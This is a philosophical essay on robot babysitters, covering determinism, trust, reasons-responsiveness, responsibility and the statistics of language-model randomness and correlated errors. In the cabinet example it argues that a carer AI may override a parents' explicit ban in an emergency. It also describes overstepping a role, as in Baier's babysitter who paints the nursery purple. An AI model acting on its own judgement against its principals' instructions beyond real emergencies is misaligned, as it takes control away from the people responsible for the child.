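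Adults might object to determinism in a robot but accept it in a person, and some early results suggested that they do accept it in people. In 2005, Nahmias and three co-authors asked people to imagine a supercomputer that works out, twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. Jeremy then robs it as predicted. Most people said that he did so of his own free will (76%) and was morally responsible (83%), so they seemed to be natural compatibilists.

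Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a more mixed result in 2007. When they asked in general terms about a deterministic universe, 84% of people said nobody there could be fully responsible. But when they described a man in that universe who kills his wife and children, 72% of a different group held him fully responsible.

Thomas Nadelhoffer, who co-wrote the 2005 study, later doubted its conclusion. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues gave 1,296 Americans either the supercomputer story or one about a universe that keeps restarting and turns out exactly the same each time. The second story is like van Inwagen's replay, except that Jeremy does the same thing every time. In some versions, a robot replaced Jeremy.

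Nadelhoffer and colleagues analysed answers only from readers who had passed a check on whether the story was deterministic. These readers then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the character would do something different. The only answer that fits the story is 0, but half of those who read about a particular character gave a higher number, as did about two thirds of those who read about people or robots in general. The researchers call this "intrusion", because readers bring their own belief in open choices into a story that rules them out.

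Readers who allowed for some chance were also much more likely to call the character free. When the story was about a particular character, 52% of them did so, compared with 27% of those who answered 0. In the stories about humans alone, 39% of those who answered 0 called the person free. So some people seem to be compatibilists, but far fewer than the 2005 figures implied.

A compatibilist could say that these readers understood the story, and that by "a chance" they may have meant only that Jeremy would have acted differently if something earlier had been different. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply that this is equally true of a robot, yet people were less inclined to give robots a chance of acting differently. The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish what any particular reader meant. The study also doesn't show that believing in chance makes people believe in freedom. The statistics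 fit better with the reverse, that readers assume Jeremy might do something else because they take him to be free.

These results create a problem for anyone who asks people to compare the determined sitter with the neighbour. Even if we stipulate that both are deterministic, many people will accept this about the robot but assume, without saying so, that the neighbour's future is open. If they then prefer the human, we can't conclude that they would treat the robot differently from a person they also believed was determined.

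### Falling in love and refusing a steak

People also think some human activities are more possible than others in a deterministic world. In *What Do People Find Incompatible With Causal Determinism?*, Bear and Knobe (2015) described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, whether people there could do one thing. Falling in love scored 6.1, composing complicated music 5.4, thinking twice about doing something immoral 3.7, and having the willpower to resist a steak 2.9.

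Bear and Knobe expected that people might find reasoning impossible, but their experiments didn't support this. In one, solving a complicated maths problem scored 5.9, the same as continuing to use heroin despite efforts to stop. Impulsive shoplifting scored 2.9, although it hardly requires careful thought. A better explanation was whether other participants saw the behaviour as active (breaking off from the flow of things) or passive (going along with it). Mental effort and spontaneity both made a behaviour seem more active. The distinction accounts for only about a fifth of the variation across 54 behaviours.

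If people think about robots in the same way, they may accept that the determined sitter can work out that calling a doctor is best, but be less willing to accept that it can call one against the parents' wishes. But McCarthy's R781 overrode a rule by fixed arithmetic, and a wish to stay healthy can cause someone to leave the steak, just as hunger can cause her to eat it. A libertarian may say that real willpower requires an undetermined effort, but that claim needs an argument, because the low score for steak doesn't show that it is true.

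### Would people trust the robot?

None of these experiments measured whether people would trust the machine, and ratings of free will are not a substitute. A parent might think the indeterministic machine is more like a person but still prefer the deterministic one in the nursery because it will behave more consistently. Another parent might distrust both because neither feels anything. The experiments also predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and people who now ask a chatbot for advice every day may have different expectations of a programmed machine.

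An experiment on trust would have to separate randomness from unreliability. If parents had to choose between the determined sitter and the weighted-random one, nearly everyone would presumably choose the first, because the second sometimes leaves a sick child without help. A fairer test would offer two robots that fail equally often, one always with the same rare kind of illness and the other at random. Some parents would also need to read about two human sitters with the same records, and the experiment would have to check that these parents hadn't assumed the humans had an open future.

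Even a clear preference in such an experiment wouldn't tell us whether parents had good reason for it. Nahmias and colleagues think that anyone who rejects the common link between consciousness and free will should explain why people believe in it and why they are wrong. That seems reasonable, and we can begin to do the same for some reactions to determinism. Someone might distrust the determined sitter because she thinks a programmed robot would go on playing a broken game. She is mistaken about this robot, and we can correct her by showing what it does when the phone line is dead. This wouldn't correct someone who distrusts the sitter because it feels nothing, since she may know exactly what the robot will do and still think that a child needs a carer who minds whether he gets better.

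## Must a carer act for reasons to be trusted?

Parents may want a sitter that cares whether their sick child gets better, not just one that reliably calls the doctor. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between trust and mere reliance. On many accounts, trusting someone includes expecting them to respond to the fact that you depend on them. Parents merely rely on a smoke alarm, so it doesn't betray them if its battery runs flat, though they may be angry with the manufacturer or themselves.

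### Reliance and trust

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept late one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. People can also rely on a carer they don't trust. Parents might leave their son with a careless cousin because the boy's grandmother lives upstairs and looks in every half-hour.

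Baier first described trust as accepting that someone could harm you through ill will, or a lack of good will, without expecting them to. *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (Baier, 1997) explains that this acceptance need not be deliberate, and that the person who trusts need not have imagined a betrayal beforehand. So her account also fits the five-year-old, who didn't choose his sitter and has probably never wondered what a bad one might do.

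Baier then refined her account to describe trust as leaving something one values in another's care. Parents can't give a babysitter instructions for every minute of the evening, so a carer needs some discretion, but must also know where it ends. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He is not a trustworthy babysitter, even if he means well.

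According to Ferrario (2025), philosophers have come to agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they still disagree about trust in AI. *Caveat usor* (2023) calls the two sides trust enthusiasts and trust sceptics. Enthusiasts want engineers to build trustworthy AI, which we could and should then trust. Sceptics reply that trust is a relationship between people, so talk of trusting a machine is a category mistake. *Caveat usor* holds that each side is partly right.

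Whether a machine can have the extra factor depends largely on what that factor is. If it is good will that someone feels, a machine without feelings can't have it. If it is a response to someone's dependence, we can look for it in what the machine does. Suppose the determined sitter gives more points to staying by the bed when nobody else in the house could help, and fewer when the grandmother is there. The family's dependence on the sitter then affects how it behaves, whereas a smoke alarm rings just as loudly when the house is empty.

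Some philosophers require less than this. We trust colleagues to do their jobs well without depending on their moral motives, and perhaps parents could trust a machine in the same way. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses a dispute between Baron, who thinks a good enough record can justify trust in an AI system that nobody can explain, and Fan, who thinks the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, parents could come to trust even the look-up sitter after enough good evenings. But its record is evidence about evenings like those it has already handled, and a sitter may also have to cope with a different kind of evening.

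### The indifferent soldier

If a machine can't act for reasons, perhaps we should keep it out of some jobs however well it performs. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue this about autonomous weapons, which operate without a human commander's direct control.

They imagine a sociopath who joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. His country is defending itself against an invasion, so its cause is just. He attacks only enemy combatants and uses no more force than the rules of war allow. He takes no pleasure in killing, but the harm he does never counts with him as a reason against doing it. Purves and colleagues expect us to find it troubling that an army would use such a man, and they think an autonomous weapon is like him. Their argument has three steps:

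1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war must act for the right reasons, and it is not enough to do what those reasons happen to favour.
2. An autonomous weapon can't act for reasons.
3. So there is a serious moral objection to letting it make these decisions, even if it makes them as well as a human soldier.

To support the first step, they extend the traditional requirement that a country go to war for the right reason, so that it also covers each soldier's decisions. They also use an everyday example to illustrate how motive affects what kind of act someone performs. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up, but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous.

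For the second step, Purves and colleagues consider two philosophical views of what it takes to treat something as a reason. On one view, the agent must have a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an act. On the other, the consideration must strike her as important when she thinks about the act. They hold that a machine can meet neither requirement. That is plausible for the look-up sitter, but more doubtful for the determined sitter, which represents the fever as counting in favour of a call.

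They say the objection to using such weapons always has some force, but other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the machines make far fewer mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) illustrates this with hypothetical figures. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement chooses the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a weapon with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. An army that insists on the soldier because he acts for better reasons accepts 150 more wrong targets in every thousand choices.

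Real soldiers also act for bad reasons, such as revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, Purves and colleagues compare the machine with an ideal soldier, and no army has such soldiers. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) also rejects their argument as unsound.

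### From the battlefield to the nursery

Suppose a childcare agency offers parents a man who is as indifferent to children as the sociopath is to his enemies. He enjoys following instructions and has never made a mistake. Most parents would probably hesitate to hire him, so the argument seems to apply to carers too.

But Purves and colleagues give reasons to treat the two cases differently. They don't want to rule out driverless cars, which may also have to make lethal choices, and they point out that a car has a peaceful purpose and would rarely face such choices. Both points also apply to a babysitter. On the other hand, they think we should set a high standard for any AI that could make morally serious decisions, and that perhaps no machine could meet it. Deciding whether a sick child needs a doctor is surely such a decision.

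Taking a life also differs from protecting one. Someone about to kill a person arguably owes it to him to have treated his life as a reason not to. It is harder to say that a rescuer owes anything similar. For example, a drowning man has no cause to complain if the stranger who throws him a lifebelt only wants a reward.

The parents may also hesitate about the indifferent man because they expect him to take worse care of the child when something happens that his instructions don't cover. If so, they care about his motives because they care about the child's safety. We can test this by supposing, unrealistically, that he would do exactly what a loving sitter would do in every possible situation. The parents may still be reluctant to leave the child with him, but their reluctance no longer seems strong enough to justify choosing a less safe sitter.

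If the neighbour loves the child and knows that the robot is much more likely to notice when he is seriously ill, her love gives her a reason to want the robot there instead of her. Parents who chose her anyway, because she loves him, would be putting her motive ahead of the child's wellbeing, which is what she herself wants. This reply works best for a single evening, when the parents mostly want the child to be safe. A child who spent years with an indifferent carer might lose something even if he was never in danger.

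Critics of Purves and colleagues have also argued that it may be enough for a commander to give an order for the right reasons, whatever motivates the soldier who carries it out. Parents could similarly say that they chose the robot and wrote its instructions out of concern for their son, so they acted for the right reasons even if the robot has none of its own. But their instructions can reflect that concern only in situations they thought of.

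### Knowing what a rule is for

Purves and colleagues draw on John McDowell's 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason" for another objection to autonomous weapons. McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which applying its rules mechanically seems wrong. Purves and colleagues argue that if engineers can only give a machine rules, it will lack the judgement to deal with such cases.

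Suppose that on another evening the same child, who has a severe nut allergy, eats a biscuit a friend put in his school bag. Within minutes his lips swell and he struggles to breathe. The sitter calls an ambulance, which is twenty minutes away. The boy's adrenaline injector, which has his name on it and holds a single measured dose, is in the medicine cabinet. The parents told the sitter not to open the cabinet, but they were thinking of fevers and cough syrup.

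The determined sitter phones for help on both evenings, so it only has to decide whether to open the cabinet as well. Leaving the cabinet shut scores 0.

| Consideration | Evening of the fever | Evening of the allergic reaction |
|---|---|---|
| What the medicine could do for the child | +2 | +10 |
| Danger of a wrong dose | −8 | −1 |
| The parents' instruction | −3 | −3 |
| Total for opening the cabinet | −9 | +6 |

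The sitter leaves the cabinet shut when the child has a fever and opens it when he can't breathe. The instruction has the same weight on both evenings, but on the second, the danger that led the parents to give it has almost disappeared. If the engineers had stored the instruction as an absolute ban, the sitter would have left the cabinet shut both times, however well it weighed everything else. So the sitter needs to represent the rule's purpose as well as the rule. It also needs to know what adrenaline does, because concern for the child doesn't provide that knowledge.

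The look-up sitter's table has a row for an ill child, absent parents and an instruction about the cabinet. The action listed there is to phone for help and leave the cabinet shut. The table has no row for an allergic reaction, so the sitter follows this one and waits for the ambulance. Its engineers can add a row the next day, but they will then need others for an expired injector, a spare in the school bag, and one that belongs to the child's older sister. The determined sitter needs no new entry for the sister's injector. If it can read the label, it will see that the dose may be wrong for the child, and it already assigns points to that danger.

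Parents base their rules on what they expect to happen, and a carer that knows why they gave a rule can tell when it no longer serves its purpose. This seems to be the best practical argument for wanting a carer that acts for reasons. Even children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it is causing harm.

McDowell's point doesn't show that machines can't do this. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that engineers don't need to write out a complete moral code, because a machine can learn from many sample cases. The determined sitter has no complete code either, only a few general concerns that can combine in ways nobody planned and that its engineers may have weighted wrongly.

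But a sitter that can make exceptions can also make them wrongly. It might mistake nettle rash for an allergic reaction, or the boy might learn to fake a wheeze to get the sweets his parents keep in the cabinet. Parents might sensibly prefer an absolute ban if their sitter runs on a language model that behaves differently when someone rewords the same facts. A sitter with broad concerns and no sense of its role could even act like Baier's babysitter, who paints the nursery purple to improve it. The sitter has to treat the parents' authority as a reason in its own right, one that an emergency can outweigh but an improvement to the decor can't.

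### Must a good carer be able to do wrong?

If a deterministic sitter weighs the reasons and they favour calling for help for the child, it can't fail to call. Someone might object that such a carer isn't really good, because it never had the chance to be bad.

Susan Wolf's essay "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980) answers this objection for people. She argues that we have reason to excuse someone who could not help doing wrong, but that we are praising a woman when we say she couldn't hurt a fly. On Wolf's view, someone can deserve full credit for an act that her good reasons determined, as long as she could have acted differently if there had been good reason to.

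Of our two robots, only the determined sitter meets that condition in cases no one listed, as the allergic reaction showed. If Wolf's view applies to machines at all, the sitter's inability to neglect the child doesn't count against it.

Harry Frankfurt called this kind of inability "volitional necessity". A person under it can't bring himself to do something because of what he cares about, and he doesn't wish that he could. In Frankfurt's example of Luther, the inability came from a conviction Luther wholly accepted, so Frankfurt saw it as an expression of his will rather than an obstacle to it. An addict may be just as unable to act differently, but he may hate the craving that moves him.

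A parent might well want a sitter who finds it unthinkable to harm a child, but people can find an act unthinkable even when it is right. Frankfurt imagines a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then can't do it when the time comes. Similarly, the neighbour might know that the boy needs the injection and still be unable to push a needle into his thigh. A good carer's inability to hurt a child should therefore give way when hurting him a little will save his life.

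Ariela Tubert, in *Ethical Machines?*, points out that we value people's freedom to choose so highly that we tolerate a great deal of wrongdoing to preserve it. We imprison criminals without trying to alter their minds, and most of us find it abhorrent when the authorities in the film *A Clockwork Orange* condition a violent man so that he can no longer choose violence. By contrast, we are happy to build good behaviour into robots, and we want them because they can't refuse the tasks we give them.

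The film is a poor model for a well-designed sitter, though. The conditioning makes the man feel sick at the thought of violence, so he can't fight even to defend himself, and it gives him no concern for other people. A sitter conditioned like that couldn't pull a dog off the child, but the determined sitter has no such aversion.

Tubert also sees a problem with how a machine could become good. Children learn ethics partly by making mistakes. Their parents teach them not to lie, and they later find out that a lie may save a life. If a machine has to learn the same way, we must let it make mistakes, but we tolerate very few from machines. When a chatbot posts racist messages, its maker takes it down, although people who post them often stay online. The alternative is to write ethics as a set of rules, which philosophers have been trying to do for centuries. Tubert thinks neither option looks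 promising.

A carer may have needed to make mistakes in the past without needing to be able to make them now. The neighbour may have become careful because she once left a gate open, but parents don't want her to remain capable of doing it again. A robot can also make many of its mistakes where no child is at risk. Tubert's own example of a learning machine, the chess program AlphaZero, became a master by playing simulated games against itself. Simulating a child accurately is much harder than simulating a chessboard, so this only reduces the difficulty. Still, it suggests that a robot could learn ethics while doing less harm than a child does.

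### What else does a child need?

Keeping a child safe is only part of caring for him. In "The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies" (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey worried more about robots taking over most of a child's care than about robots minding a child for an occasional evening. They feared that children raised this way might not form secure attachments, and that robots which seemed to care would deceive them.

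Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children’s Brain Development*, list what infants need from whoever looks after them, including touch, smell, eye contact, facial expressions and emotional responses. A baby can't put his needs into words, so he learns through bodily contact that he is part of a caring relationship. Present-day robots can sing a lullaby or imitate a smile, but they have no heartbeat or warm skin. Evers and Farisco add that this could change, and warn against assuming that a human carer must be better.

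Evers and Farisco draw mainly on research into how infants develop, including evidence that a severe lack of stimulation can damage the brain. This research supports their concern about robots that replace nearly all human contact, but it gives no reason to think that a five-year-old who sees his parents every day would suffer from one evening with a machine. They themselves say that the answer depends on the type, context and extent of the care, and on the child's age.

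Evers and Farisco also worry about robots that show joy they can't feel. A child used to a robot's even temper might find real human emotion frightening and withdraw from it. If only the child's experience matters, though, a good enough imitation might do. Human carers also put on a cheerful face when they are tired, and some are violent. Evers and Farisco accept that a neutral robot would arguably be preferable to a carer like that.

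A robot can offer some comfort without pretending. If the boy asks "Are you worried about me?", a sitter that feels nothing would mislead him by saying yes, but it could truthfully say that it will stay until the ambulance comes. "I want you to get better" would be closer to the truth from the determined sitter, which acts to make him better, than from the look-up sitter, which has no such aim. R781, with its doll's face and motherly voice, deceived a baby who could not have understood the truth and might have died without the disguise.

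In 2026, parents who use machines for childcare use them mostly to watch, entertain and teach their children. A camera alerts them when a baby stirs, and a toy or a tablet tells a story. Evers and Farisco describe robots that go further, with functions such as remote contact with parents, lessons, feeding and changing nappies. They cite research on ChiCaRo, a robot through which an absent adult can interact with a baby or toddler, and a month-long home study of a robot for autistic children. These examples show what robots can do but not how many families use them, and they fall far short of leaving a robot in sole charge of a sick child.

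How much a robot sitter would help or harm depends on what other childcare is available. Evers and Farisco report that 86% of Swedish children aged one to five were enrolled in nurseries in 2022. Italy's nurseries had places for at most 28% of young children in 2021, and for only about 10% in parts of the south. A robot could give an Italian mother time to work or study. In Sweden, a cheap robot might tempt the government to save money by closing good nurseries. Children who had spent the day away from their parents might also spend the evening with a robot.

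### Who answers for harm?

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians by mistake, there might be nobody we could fairly blame. The machine can't suffer punishment, the programmers may not have foreseen what it would do, and the commander may understand the machine even less than the programmers do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Purves and colleagues mention the reverse, a merit gap, in which a machine does something admirable and nobody deserves the praise, though they find this much less worrying.

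Suppose the boy is seriously harmed because his sitter left the injector in the cabinet. If the look-up sitter was in charge, investigators can point to the missing row and ask why its engineers sold it for evenings they hadn't listed. If it was a determined sitter whose engineers typed in its points, investigators can ask who chose them. Responsibility is harder to assign if the sitter learned its points from thousands of other families. Tubert notes that a manufacturer is responsible when a vacuum cleaner malfunctions, but that parents eventually stop being responsible for what their children do. She asks when, if ever, responsibility would pass from a company to its robot in the same way.

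It would be convenient for the company if that happened early. But being able to act for reasons doesn't make a machine able to answer for harm. It can't pay compensation, and it can't feel remorse if it feels nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots that have to make moral distinctions will sometimes get things wrong, so they should at least be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. A sitter with this ability could learn from an angry parent that it had given the cabinet rule too much weight. The next child would benefit, but the angry parent would still want a person to answer for what had happened.

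*On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) suggests that trustworthiness belongs to a network of relations, in which people still play a fundamental part, and not to the machine alone. For a robot sitter, the network would include the engineers who set or trained its points, the company that maintains it and the parents who decide when to use it. The parents can trust these people in Baier's full sense, because people can have good will towards a child they have never met and can betray those who depend on them. To do so sensibly, the parents need to know before they leave the house who will take their call if the robot can't cope, and who will be accountable if the child comes to harm.

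## How do determinism and randomness change the risk?

Two robot sitters can leave a sick child without help equally often and still be dangerous in different ways. One might fail at random, so any family could be affected on any evening. The other might have a fixed flaw that makes it, and every other robot running the same program, fail every child with one rare illness. Parents can't tell from the failure rate alone which kind they have, but the difference affects how many children come to harm at once and how much engineers can learn from a test.

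### Where chance enters a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate program, the decoder, then picks a token and adds it to the text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the scoring is deterministic under controlled conditions. Randomness normally enters when the decoder picks a token.

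A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter. If the options have scores z₁, z₂ and so on, and T is the temperature, the probability of option i is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

Suppose there are only two options and their scores differ by 1. The decoder picks the higher-scoring option 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just picks the highest-scoring option every time.

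Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support assistant with four possible next steps, which score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Pass the case to a person | Ask a question | Refuse the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The weighted-random sitter uses the same formula. Its multiplier of 1.73 per point corresponds to a temperature of about 1.8, and the multiplier of 57 to about 0.25.

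To pick a token, the decoder usually draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. In the middle row of the table, a number below 0.637 makes the assistant look up the order, a number from 0.637 to 0.839 makes it pass the case on, and so on. The same number always gives the same result, so two copies of a model with the same text, settings and seed will write the same answer if their calculations match exactly.

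A different token matters little if it only changes the wording. But when a model controls tools, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a few tokens can decide which tool it uses, and its later actions build on the result. If a robot sitter writes "I should wait" instead of "I should call", it may spend the next hour acting on that sentence. Engineers can limit the danger by letting the decoder choose only among the few most likely tokens. With a limit of three, the assistant in the table could never refuse the request at this step. With no limit, it would refuse about once in 53 draws at a temperature of 1.

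### Why a temperature of zero can still give different answers

At a temperature of 0 the decoder doesn't draw a random number, so the same question should always get the same answer, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when it was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0.

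A model's scores for the same input can change slightly when the server gets busier, because of rounding. Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server saves time by processing many people's requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions.

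All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City", and the answers kept diverging from there. When the researchers rewrote the software to do its additions in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the new software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), this fix is starting to appear in the software that companies use to run models.

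Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server was arguably deterministic, because the same set of requests would have produced the same answers. The user didn't know about the other requests. A robot sitter that relied on such a server would pass the rerun test for determinism if the rerun included every other family's requests. The parents couldn't arrange such a rerun, though, so they might see the robot respond differently on Monday and Tuesday to a child in the same condition.

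Rounding can change a choice only when two options are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs that diverged at a choice between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Similarly, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

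Rounding can still affect the decision of a sitter that prefers calling the doctor by 6 points to 2, if the sitter reasons at length first. Such a model makes many choices between wordings that score almost equally, and one early change can alter the reasoning that follows. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12. The variation on that test disappeared with more precise arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 bits instead of 16.

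### Taking the best option or drawing by lot

Suppose a sitter gives one act a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and these weights are the true chances that each act is right. If the sitter always takes the first act, it is right 90% of the time. If it picks at random using those weights, it is right 82% of the time, because there is a 0.81 chance that it picks the first act and that act is right (0.9 × 0.9), and a 0.01 chance that it picks the second and that one is right (0.1 × 0.1).

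If the better of two options has probability p of being right, using a lottery that picks it with probability p, rather than always picking it, lowers the success rate by (2p − 1)(1 − p). The loss is greatest at p = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points. It is zero at p = 0.5, when both options are equally likely to be right, so the sitter's tie-breaking lottery does not lower the success rate.

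Drawing several times and following the majority recovers most of the loss. With five draws, the sitter picks the better act 99.1% of the time and is right 89.3% of the time. More draws bring its accuracy closer to 90% but never above it, because they don't reduce the sitter's uncertainty about the child.

However, the act most likely to turn out right isn't always the best one. If a child has a 10% chance of being seriously ill, waiting will be fine nine times out of ten. But suppose missing a serious illness is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary call. Waiting then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and calling has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The sitter should call every time, although most of its calls will be unnecessary. A lottery weighted by the chance of being right would make it wait on nine evenings out of ten.

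### One failure in a thousand

Even a low failure rate per decision can make a failure likely over many decisions. If a sitter makes n independent decisions, each with a chance p of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 63% over 1,000 decisions. A sitter that makes 20 such decisions an evening reaches 1,000 in 50 evenings.

The calculation assumes that each decision carries a new risk of failure. That assumption fits a sitter that fails by chance, but a deterministic sitter that handles an ordinary bedtime well will handle an identical one equally well the next night. A new risk arises only when it faces a situation it hasn't handled before.

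The contrast is greater across a fleet. Suppose 10,000 families own identical sitters, and each sitter meets the same case. If each sitter independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, about ten children go without help, and the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If the sitters are deterministic and in the same state, either all of them fail or none does. If a flaw in the deterministic program affects one case in a thousand, both fleets fail an average of ten children per case over many cases. But the random fleet's failures are spread across the cases, while the deterministic fleet fails all 10,000 children in one case out of a thousand and none in the rest.

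A new virus might make children unusually drowsy without causing fever or crying. The determined sitter assigns no points to drowsiness, so it would wait in every house. A hospital could cope with ten children who arrived late, but probably not with 10,000. However, such a failure is easy to notice and investigate. Engineers can reproduce it, add the missing points and correct every robot at once. When a sitter fails by chance, engineers may rerun the same evening and see nothing wrong.

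Randomising each robot's choice is a poor way to avoid these mass failures. If the weighted-random sitter misjudged the new illness and gave waiting a probability of 0.9, about 9,000 of the 10,000 robots would wait and 1,000 would call for help by chance. But on evenings when the sitter's judgement is sound, the same randomness leaves about 1,000 children without help they would otherwise have had. If the harm per child is the same in both cases, randomising reduces total harm only when the sitter's judgement is wrong more often than right.

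Families could instead buy sitters with different designs, so that a flaw in one would not be in the others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing the danger of sharing one design. A shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because all its users make the same mistakes.

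### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying language models from different companies may give less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

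Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the questions may have leaked into the models' training text, though, which would complicate the comparison.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such findings depend on what we would expect from independent models. Two models may both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones without having anything else in common. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions both models get wrong, but one wrong answer to a question can be more tempting than the others, to people as well as models.

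Shared mistakes matter most when one system is supposed to check another. Suppose a robot sitter misses one serious illness in 100, and the parents add a second AI that also misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both will miss only one illness in 10,000. But if the second AI misses 60% of the illnesses that the first one misses, both will miss 60 in 10,000. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A thermometer with an alarm might be a better second check than another language model, since it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

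### What a clean test record proves

Suppose engineers run a sitter through 3,000 simulated evenings without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put the 95% upper limit near 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a sitter meets Balaguer's standard of at most one chance in ten million, they would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

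This reasoning works only if the trials are independent and resemble the evenings the sitter will face. Three thousand evenings with healthy children would show very little about how the sitter handles fevers. How much we learn from repeating a trial depends on whether the sitter uses chance.

| Test without failures | Deterministic sitter | Sitter that fails by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same evening 3,000 times | Shows no more than one run would | Limits the failure rate on that evening to about 0.1% |
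| 3,000 evenings drawn at random, once each | Limits the share of evenings on which it fails to about 0.1% | Limits its average failure rate to about 0.1% |

If a deterministic sitter passes an evening once, it will pass again on exactly the same inputs until someone changes the program, so each evening needs only one run. But the agents that Libert and colleagues tested sometimes reversed their behaviour when only the wording changed, so a pass on one description of a feverish child doesn't guarantee a pass on another.

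Nominally deterministic models also need repeated runs, because rounding on the server can change their output. For single-run tests at a temperature of 0, Yuan and colleagues recommend the more precise 32-bit arithmetic. When resources allow, they recommend sampling at a higher temperature, running each test several times and reporting how much the results vary.

Determinism is also useful after an accident. If a sitter has recorded its inputs, settings and seed, investigators can rerun the evening and watch it make the same decision. Hydari and Iqbal add that investigators must also restore whatever the machine looked up at the time, since web pages and databases can change even if the seed stays the same. Even a sitter with a quantum noise source can be replayed if it records each reading, because engineers can feed the same readings back in.

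### Succeeding half the time

News about AI progress often concerns what a model can do at least some of the time, but parents need to know what a sitter does nearly every time. Figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, show the difference. METR measures the difficulty of a task, usually in software, by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which the curve predicts success four times out of five.

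For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR found a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If we extend a curve through those two points to 99%, the horizon is about half a minute.

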